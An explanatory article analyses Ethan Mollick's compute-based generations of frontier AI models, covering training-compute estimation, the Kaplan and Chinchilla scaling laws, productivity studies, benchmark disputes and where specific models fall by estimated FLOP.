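# Ethan Mollick's generations of frontier AI models by training compute

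## What the generation labels mean

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, sorts the largest language models into generations by how much computation was used to train them. Each generation takes about ten times as much as the one before it. He proposed the labels, Gen1 to Gen4, in *Scaling* (2024) and applied them to new models five months later in *A new generation of AIs* (2025).

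### The quantity behind the labels

A language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and makes its predictions with parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run that produces the finished model, excluding earlier experiments. Mollick says a modern smartphone would take 634,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

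*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, describes the two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and acquires most of its knowledge. In post-training, which covers all the training that follows, developers teach the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills, such as coding. Inference compute is separate from training compute. It is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers someone, and Mollick does not count it when defining his generations.

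Nobody has to count the operations one at a time. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out a shortcut from the structure of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then adds a backward pass, a calculation of how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. The sum is 6 FLOP for every parameter and every token of training text:

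training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula is an approximation. For example, Kaplan and colleagues ignored the computation needed to relate each token to the others in a passage, which is a small share of the total when the model is large and the passage short. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the formula the common approximation, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still uses it to compare models.

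Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published both numbers used in the formula. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports. Mollick listed the model as Gen2, which fits his definition.

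The formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, so neither number determines a model's generation alone. Trinity Large, one of the models in the *UberWeb* comparison, has 400 billion parameters, nearly as many as Llama 3.1 405B. But it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 13 billion of them, and the formula counts only these active parameters. With 17 trillion tokens of training text, its training compute was 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the Llama model's, which puts it in Gen1. Mollick tends to speak of bigger models and more computation as one thing (he warned his readers that he would oversimplify), but his definitions are based on computation.

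### The definitions of September 2024

| Label | Years | Training compute | Training cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen1 | 2022 | under 10^25 FLOP | $10 million or less | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| Gen2 | 2023–2024 | roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | perhaps $100 million or more | GPT-4 |
| Gen3 | 2025?–2026? | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | $1 billion or more | GPT-5 and Grok 3, both then still to come |
| Gen4 | "in a couple of years" | no range | possibly over $10 billion | none |

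The question marks are Mollick's. The pattern suggests 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP for Gen4, but he did not state that range. He wrote that few of the insiders he had spoken to expected the benefits of scaling to run out before Gen4. He thought growth to a thousand times beyond Gen3 by the end of the decade was possible, though not clear.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, a Gen2 model, on around 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days. Moving up a generation requires ten times as much computation, through more chips, faster chips or a longer run.

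Mollick called his labels "very rough" and said they were his own simplification, not industry terms. He wanted them because AI companies are secretive about their models and give them names that don't indicate their size. He also held that models within a factor of ten of each other have roughly similar abilities. If so, a coarse label loses little. His example was the five models that led head-to-head comparisons at the time, all of which he counted as Gen2: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B. He tried them on the same questions, or as many as each could handle.

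This evidence is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of AI models, puts the five between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is less than a factor of two and a half, so their similarity is little evidence that two models at opposite ends of a generation would also be similar. The makers of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also published too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI inferred the compute of those three from their scores on standard tests. Because these estimates assume a link between compute and performance, they cannot confirm that similar compute produces similar performance. Only the figures for Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B are based on details of their training.

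Models with similar training compute can fall into different generations. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is Gen2 and one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 is Gen3, although the second used only about a fifth more compute. Meanwhile, the first shares its Gen2 label with models that used a ninth of its compute. Any scale with cut-off points has this problem, which hardly matters for a teaching device but matters more if someone reads the label as a measurement.

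### What changed in February 2025

By the time of Mollick's second post, there was a Gen3 model, xAI's Grok 3. He at first counted Claude 3.7 too, until Anthropic told him that it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He now described Gen3 models both as using over 10^26 FLOP in training and as using over ten times the computing power of GPT-4.

The two tests for Gen3, 10^26 FLOP and ten times GPT-4's training compute, set different thresholds. Mollick puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 from the hardware and the length of the run. Ten times GPT-4 is therefore about 2 × 10^26, double the other threshold. A model between the two thresholds counts as Gen3 only under the lower one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may be such a model, since Epoch AI puts it at 1.5 × 10^26 in an estimate it marks as speculative. Grok 3 passes both tests. It used an estimated 4.6 ×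 10^26 FLOP, about twenty times as much as GPT-4, and was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26.

The mismatch arises because Mollick draws his boundaries at round powers of ten but thinks of generations relative to GPT-4, which is slightly above a boundary. Round numbers are easier to remember, but the comparison with GPT-4 is closer to what he cared about, a jump in scale from a model his readers had used.

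In the February post, Mollick also drops Gen3's price bracket and its upper limit of 10^27 FLOP. He adds that all Gen3 models will be able to operate as Reasoners, his word for models that work through a problem at length before answering. This ability depends on how developers train and run a model rather than on how much compute they spend on it.

### Where the definitions are loose

Gen1 has an upper compute limit but no lower one. Mollick described BloombergGPT, a financial model trained with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, as an example of a small model that GPT-4 generally beat. By compute it is Gen1, and so is a model trained with forty times as much. The smallest model in the *UberWeb* comparison, at 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, would also be Gen1, though it is several hundred times below the limit. The lack of a lower limit matters less if the labels apply only to frontier models, the largest of their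 time, as Mollick intended. But he also said there were many Gen1 models, including open-source ones, which suggests that he did not apply this restriction very strictly.

Each label also combines an amount of compute, a training cost and a level of capability, as if the three always rose together. Cost is the easiest to separate from the others. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI's compute estimate places the model well within Gen2, which Mollick said might cost $100 million or more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a cost of about $500 million for Grok 4, the successor to Grok 3, while Mollick had expected Gen3 models to cost $1 billion or more. A reader who knows only what a model cost could easily place it a generation too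 low.

Capability is harder to define precisely, since "the capability of GPT-4" is not a quantity. If a company used better methods to match GPT-4 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would be Gen2 by capability but Gen1 by training compute. Mollick gave no rule for such cases. It makes sense to classify models by compute and treat price and capability as typical features of each generation, because the numerical ranges are the only part of the definitions that anyone can check against an estimate.

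Mollick's arithmetic for a generational step is also loose. He wrote that each generation needs a tenfold increase in data and computing power for a bigger model. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training on ten times the data takes ten times the compute even if the model gets no bigger. If a developer splits a tenfold increase in compute evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of about 3.2. Growing both tenfold would take a hundred times the compute, which is two of Mollick's generations.

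In February Mollick wrote "10^26 FLOPS" when he meant a total number of operations. With a capital S, the abbreviation usually means operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. The two are easy to confuse because people also rate AI chips and computing centres in FLOPS. A computer running at 10^26 FLOPS would finish a Gen3 training run in one to ten seconds.

### OpenAI's numbering

OpenAI's model names once indicated scale, despite Mollick's complaint about obscure names. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI staff member telling colleagues that they treated "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Epoch AI likewise finds that OpenAI raised training compute around a hundredfold with each whole number until GPT-5. Since each of Mollick's generations is a tenfold increase, one whole GPT number spans two generations, and half a number spans one.

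The half steps fit his examples well. GPT-3.5 powered the chatbot that he used to define Gen1, and GPT-4 defined Gen2. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology that the model was "at that next order of magnitude". Asked why it was not GPT-5, Chen said it followed the pattern of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, as The Decoder also reported. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access and put the model's pretraining compute at ten times that of GPT-4. That is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one Mollick generation above GPT-4.

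Mollick's generations and OpenAI's version numbers diverge at GPT-5. Mollick had tentatively listed it as a Gen3 model. Under OpenAI's old convention, it should have used a hundred times the compute of GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is above the Gen3 range; Transformer gives the trend figure as a round 10^27. The model OpenAI released in August 2025 met neither expectation. Epoch AI judges that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. From then on, a higher GPT number no longer meant a larger training run, so customers again faced the problem Mollick had set out to solve, which was how to tell the scale of a model.

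### What Mollick used the labels for

In September 2024, Mollick used the labels mostly to show readers without a technical background that five products with unrelated names were comparable rivals and that larger models were coming. By February 2025, he was basing advice on them. He wrote that managers would need to update their beliefs about what AI could do. He thought many companies were stuck in an "automation mindset" and used AI to speed up email and meeting notes, which he likened to judging a smartphone by its phone calls. He urged them to ask what new things they could now attempt, and not to commit everything to one model, since the next would soon overtake it.

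A generation label suits this purpose because it gives busy people a simple reason to look again, since what they concluded from trying the last generation may be out of date. Yet several of the demonstrations behind the advice came from Claude 3.7, which falls below Gen3 on Mollick's own scale. One was a customer guide to a teaching game, which the model wrote from a 24-page academic paper. The advice may well have been right, but it depended less on the extra factor of ten than the post implied.

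Mollick also used the labels to forecast. Grok 3 had the highest test scores he had seen from any base model (one without added training in reasoning), and he took this as a sign that greater scale still improved models. With more companies preparing models of that size, he thought there was a good chance that AI would keep improving. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), published that week, links scale to capability more flatly: "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." Mollick was more careful, writing that the scaling laws are observations about what has happened when companies put massive resources into AI, not constants of the universe. His forecast depended on those laws continuing to hold.

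## What ten times more training compute buys

Mollick based his generations on what he called a scaling law, the observation that larger models, trained with more data and compute, are more capable. The scaling laws that researchers have fitted are narrower and relate compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Showing that lower loss makes a model more useful requires further evidence.

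### The law of 2020

At each point in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.67 corresponds to about 7%.

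Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted curves to their losses. They found that if a developer picks the right size of model for the compute available,

loss ∝ compute^(−0.050)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. A model that starts at a loss of 3 would go to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12 with successive tenfold increases. Each step is a little smaller than the one before, but the curve looks almost straight on a chart where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. This is the sense in which Mollick, in *A new generation of AIs*, says that ten times the computing power typically brings a "linear increase" in performance. Each roughly equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, or six of Mollick's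 generations.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they wrote that it must do so before the loss reaches zero. Their largest runs used about 10^21 FLOP (estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens), a ten-thousandth of what a Gen2 model needs. Applying the 11% figure to Mollick's generations therefore means extrapolating far beyond their data.

### A floor under the loss

Text is partly unpredictable. However good a model is, it cannot know what name a novelist will choose for a character, so some loss always remains. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included this floor in a formula that they fitted to more than 400 training runs:

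loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original constants fitted these points poorly. They also implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had found about 20 by two other methods. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. Rounding in the published paper made the fit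 worse.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E (the floor) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Fall in total loss from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Fall in the loss above the floor | 30% | 34% |

The last two rows apply the formula to the step across Gen2, assuming the best split between parameters and tokens. With the corrected constants, total loss falls from 1.912 to 1.880, or 1.7%. That is far less than Kaplan's 11%, but most of the difference comes from the amount of compute at which the two are compared. Between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, within the range Kaplan's team studied, the corrected formula gives a 13% fall, and the next tenfold increase gives 10%. By 10^25 FLOP, most of the avoidable loss is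 already gone, and ten times more compute removes a third of the small amount left.

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes the same share of the remaining avoidable loss. The drop in loss from one of Mollick's generations to the next is therefore about a third smaller than the drop before it.

These figures are rough. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the loss floor with a standard error of 0.03, about as large as the whole predicted fall in loss from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Their data also come from training runs that used far less compute than Gen2 models.

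### How to divide the extra compute

The tenfold increase in data that Mollick called for in One Useful Thing is more than the research recommends. Kaplan's team advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that, with ten times the compute, this meant 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann's experiments instead favoured increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule for every model, regardless of run length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and so understated what less data could achieve.

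Under the corrected formula, the best model at 10^25 FLOP has about 310 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion training tokens. At 10^26 FLOP, it has about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens.

By the corrected formula, spending the whole increase on data, as Mollick's figure implies, would waste more than a third of the compute. The model would reach the same loss as a balanced one trained with about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Less extreme splits waste very little. In *GPT-4.5: "Not a frontier model"?*, Nathan Lambert (2025) guessed that OpenAI had reached ten times GPT-4's compute with five times the parameters and twice the data. That split would do about as well as a balanced one with 9.4 times the compute instead of ten. Mollick's figure for data is wrong by a factor of three, but his idea of a generation still holds because it depends on total compute.

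The smaller of two equally good models is also more practical. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that it costs less to run, and a company with many users pays that cost every day.

### From loss to skill

The 1.7% fall in loss from a tenfold increase in training compute can understate how much a model improves for users. Loss is an average over every token, including many that are easy for any large model, such as the second half of a common phrase, while the hard tokens matter more to users. Small improvements can also compound. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 90% of the time solves the whole problem 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it solves the problem 60% of the time. The same improvement would hardly change the score on a test where the model already answers nearly everything correctly or is still far from the answer.

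An experiment by Hoffmann's team shows how loosely a model's loss is connected to its test scores. They trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 1.3% below Gopher's. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

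The two models used the same amount of compute, so Mollick's labels can't distinguish them, and neither could any finer scale based on compute.

### The evidence Mollick cited

Mollick argued from examples rather than from loss. His first was that GPT-4 generally outperformed BloombergGPT. Bloomberg had trained its model partly on its own large store of financial data, and it was good at tasks such as judging the sentiment of a financial document. GPT-4 had no special training in finance, but it used about a hundred times the compute. The example is memorable and useful to a company considering building its own specialised model, but it is weak evidence about compute because different companies built the two models with different data and methods. Gopher and Chinchilla show how much such choices can matter even when compute is equal.

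His second example, an experiment, is better evidence. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided, as a measure of skill, and then five more. Merali randomly assigned the translators to one of 13 language models or to a group that worked without AI. Three experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale, and good grades earned a bonus.

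Having any model at all cut the average time for a text from about ten minutes to about seven. Among those who had a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute brought three further gains:

- They finished 12.3% faster.
- Their grades rose by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations.
- They earned 16.1% more per minute, including bonuses.

Slower translators gained the most speed. Those who had taken longer than the median on the text they translated unaided saved 21.1% of their time with each tenfold increase in training compute, and the others saved 4.9%.

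Mollick took this as a sign that scaling helps with all sorts of productive work. Merali was more cautious, noting that he had tested one skill on short tasks, with models that spanned little more than two orders of magnitude of compute. The largest took on the order of 10^25 FLOP to train, so the experiment included no Gen3 models. Larger models also tended to be newer, so some of the apparent effect of compute may come from better methods.

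In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own fields, such as evaluating contracts or preparing slides. The experiment again used 13 models and a group without AI. Task time fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released. A tenfold increase in compute went with a 6.3% cut, half the effect in the translation experiment, but the estimate was imprecise (p ≈ 0.31) and could easily be chance. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better methods, but that division rests on the same imprecise estimate.

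Merali also measured the quality of the work. When the models did the analytical and writing tasks alone, their grades rose by half a point on the seven-point scale for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. When people worked with the models, the grades stayed at about 4.35 whatever the model's size. People improved the drafts of weak models and made those of strong ones worse. Merali restricted participants to a plain chatbot, so the result might not carry over to tools that do more of the work themselves. Still, it is evidence against assuming that simply giving staff a new generation of models will noticeably improve their work.

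### Grok 3's scores

Until February 2025, nobody outside the AI companies could check whether the trend continued into Gen3. Mollick took Grok 3's scores as a sign that it did, and *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, drew much the same conclusion.

The scores were soon disputed. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the reasoning version of Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. The model made 64 attempts at each problem, and its most common answer was the one counted. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives its score with a single attempt as 77.3%. An OpenAI employee objected that people were comparing the higher figure with the 86.6% scored by OpenAI's o3-mini. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored lower than both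 o3-mini and the smaller Grok 3 mini, which scored 82%.

The objection was fair, but it doesn't affect Mollick's inference, which was about the model without reasoning. xAI published separate scores for that version. They can be compared with OpenAI's scores for GPT-4.5, the other model of about this size, with GPT-4o as the Gen2 comparison. All the figures come from the companies that made the models.

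| Test | GPT-4o | Grok 3, reasoning off | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 52.2% | 36.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 75.4% | 71.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 43.6% | 62.5% |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 69.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

Both larger models beat GPT-4o on all four tests. These scores support Mollick and are consistent with a continuing scaling law, though they don't measure it. The gains range from 4 to 43 points, and the two models improved most in different areas. Grok 3 is far ahead in mathematics and GPT-4.5 in factual recall. If compute alone explained the gains, the models should have improved in more similar ways. Each company's choice of data and later training must account for much of the difference, and may also have helped both models beat GPT-4o.

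### The disappointment over GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 should have been a cleaner test, since the same company had made its predecessors and built this one mainly by scaling up pretraining. Many people found it underwhelming. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long predicted that pure scaling would hit a wall, called it "mostly a nothing burger" in *Hot take*. He pointed out that the model still made things up and made stupid errors, and he thought Grok 3 had not changed much either.

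Lambert, a researcher at the institute Ai2 who is much more optimistic about scaling, also saw no clear jump in measured capabilities. He had expected this round to have obvious effects, but GPT-4.5 ranked in the middle on most coding and technical tests. It cost $75 per million tokens of input, thirty times as much as GPT-4o. People disagreed even about its writing. OpenAI reported that its testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question, but most people in Andrej Karpathy's informal polls preferred the smaller model. Lambert still concluded that scaling was not dead and that GPT-4.5 was "ahead of its time", because its benefits would appear once developers combined it with other advances such as reasoning.

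None of this shows whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling trend, because disappointed users were comparing it with what they had hoped for. The blogger tmychow compared it with the trend in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, using eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods should not have changed much in that time, so differences between the models should mostly reflect compute. The blogger fitted a curve relating the models' compute to their benchmark scores, extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute, and found GPT-4.5 on or above the curve.

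The analysis has weaknesses. The largest Llama model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the blogger had to extrapolate the curve to six or seven times as much compute to reach GPT-4.5. OpenAI also used different methods from Meta. A model can land on the curve because better post-training made up for a weaker return on compute, and a reader commented under the post that outsiders can't rule this out without access to the model before post-training. However, the blogger's second calculation, which started from GPT-4 and allowed for two years of better methods, gave a similar result.

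On balance the evidence favours the trend, and a tenfold increase in compute seems to have produced about the improvement it predicted. Marcus was right that returns diminish, but a power law has diminishing returns from the start, and no scaling law predicted that errors would vanish at 10^26 FLOP. A simpler explanation for the disappointment, given by tmychow, is that users compared GPT-4.5 with OpenAI's latest models and not with GPT-4. In the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models, which had already improved on GPT-4 by other means.

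### The time between generations

A tenfold increase in the training compute of frontier models takes about 15 to 20 months, depending on the growth rate. Merali's translation paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that this compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, which means a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months. Among the models in Merali's later experiment, it grew by a factor of about 6.1 a year, which shortens the time to 15 months.

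The first Gen2 and Gen3 models fit a growth rate of five times a year well. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and xAI announced Grok 3 23 months later, in February 2025. At that rate, compute would have grown about 22 times between the two, and Grok 3 used an estimated twenty times as much as GPT-4. Mollick suggests that compute might reach a thousand times the Gen3 level by the end of the decade, which would not require faster growth. Starting from Grok 3, a thousandfold increase would take about 4.3 years, until the middle of 2029. Companies would need enough money, chips and electricity for three more tenfold increases in a row.

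## Which models belong to which generation

Placing a model in one of Mollick's generations requires knowing its training compute, which most developers don't disclose. Unlike Meta with Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI publish too little about their leading models to calculate it directly, so outsiders have to estimate it from the chips, the price or the test scores.

### Working from the chips

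An AI chip has a peak speed, the number of FLOP it could perform each second if it never had to wait. In practice it often waits for data from memory or from other chips, so a training run achieves only part of the peak. The estimate is therefore:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of their chips' peak speed. Training compute is easy to calculate when a developer reports its chip time. OpenAI said it trained ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At 30% of the V100's peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the run used about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

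xAI disclosed less about Grok 3. Tom's Hardware reported Elon Musk's statement that the company had pretrained it on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with ten times the compute of Grok 2. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If the run lasted three months and achieved 40% of the peak, the sum is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

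The three months and the 40% are both guesses. A run of two to four months at 30% to 50% of the peak gives 1.6 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, all of which is Gen3. Even at 30%, xAI would have had to finish in under 39 days to stay below 10^26.

Musk's comparison with Grok 2 supports this estimate. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and multiplying that by Musk's factor of ten gives almost the same result as above. Epoch AI's own figure for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is about 50% higher. Grok 3 gets the same label either way, which is one advantage of such coarse labels.

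Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double a developer's FLOP count on the same H100s in the same time, because the chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit and Epoch AI counts an operation the same way whatever its precision. Tom's Hardware also reported that xAI was about to expand its cluster to 200,000 chips. A cluster of that size running 8-bit arithmetic for three months at 40% of peak speed would reach about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, just past the top of Gen3.

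### How wrong an estimate can be

Epoch AI grades each estimate as "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". It is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 3 for Confident estimates, 10 for Likely ones and 31 for Speculative ones. Because a generation covers only a factor of 10, the 90% range for a Likely estimate in the exact middle of Gen2 runs from the upper part of Gen1 to the middle of Gen3.

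GPT-4 is the reference point for Mollick's scale, and the guide uses it as an example of a Speculative estimate because outsiders know its hardware and training time only from secondhand reports. The grade describes the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and size of training data), so a compute figure may be more certain than its grade suggests.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute and uses the curve to find how much compute would produce the new model's score. It then takes the median across tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models because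 their scores also depend on inference compute.

### The Claude 3.7 correction

Mollick published his second post on 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7, and at first called both Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 Gen3 models. He reported in One Useful Thing that Anthropic then contacted him and said Claude 3.7 "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. He added a note at the top of the post and changed the text to describe Claude 3.7 as advanced but not Gen3.

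The price and the compute that Anthropic gave Mollick are consistent. Epoch AI assumes that renting an H100 costs $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. At $2 an hour and 40% of the chip's peak performance, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded from the same remark about cost that Claude 3.7 had used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is almost exactly the range of Gen2.

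Mollick's correction was incomplete, because his opening sentence still introduces Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 together as "the first of a new generation". A TechSpot news item about the post called both models Gen3 and described a "quantum leap" in training compute. Its next sentences closely follow the corrected wording, in which only Grok 3 has the extra compute, so the writer may have read the corrected post and still misunderstood it.

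Willison (2025) quoted the correction on his blog on 2 March. Lambert wrote that, with it, Anthropic had "unintentionally confirmed" that its next models would use roughly ten times the compute, though Anthropic had said only "much bigger", without giving a multiple. Claude Opus 4 was released in May 2025. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is only about four times the figure for Claude 3.7, and Epoch's newer data give no figure for Opus 4.

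Mollick made a similar mistake about OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and never corrected it. The post says that o3, then unreleased, "also seems to be a Gen3 model, with excellent performance". Epoch AI puts o3's training compute below about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's, which makes it Gen2. Mollick may have inferred the model's size from its performance, which is especially risky with a reasoning model.

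### The models sorted

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the hardest model to place. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of around 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. That is the boundary between Gen3 and Gen4. Greenblatt later lowered his guess to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, well inside Gen3.

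Every figure in this table is an outside estimate.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Source and basis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from hardware and length of run | Gen2 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, from hardware and xAI's statements | Gen3 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, graded Likely | Gen2 |
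| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10^26 | Karpathy and Lambert, as ten times GPT-4 | probably Gen3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | under 6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, as less than three times GPT-4 | Gen2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, graded Speculative | Gen3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, graded Speculative | probably Gen2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 | Greenblatt, from Anthropic's compute supply | Gen3 or the edge of Gen4 |
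| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, graded Likely | Gen1, just |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | no estimate | | unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | no estimate | | unknown |

GPT-4.5 is better labeled Gen3, although an older Epoch AI list estimates its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make it Gen2. That estimate seems to be based on test scores, a method that would underestimate the compute of a model with disappointing scores. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's later view that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5 and probably only slightly less than Grok 4.

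GPT-5's place in Gen2 is uncertain. Its compute estimate would need to be only 50% higher to reach 10^26, and Epoch AI's grade for the estimate allows for an error many times larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the boundary between Gen1 and Gen2, which is too close to say which side it is on. Taken literally, Mollick's definitions put this 2026 model in Gen1, the label he created for ChatGPT-3.5.

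Many of the leading models of 2026 can't be sorted into generations because Epoch AI has no compute figure for them. These include GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI does have figures for some other 2026 models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone can download the weights of these two models. Both used comparatively little training compute, so a chart of known compute would make it look as if training runs were getting smaller. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run.

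### How Mollick's forecasts turned out

Mollick named two Gen3 models in advance. One of them, xAI's Grok 3, arrived in the first of the two years he had suggested and comfortably fits the definition.

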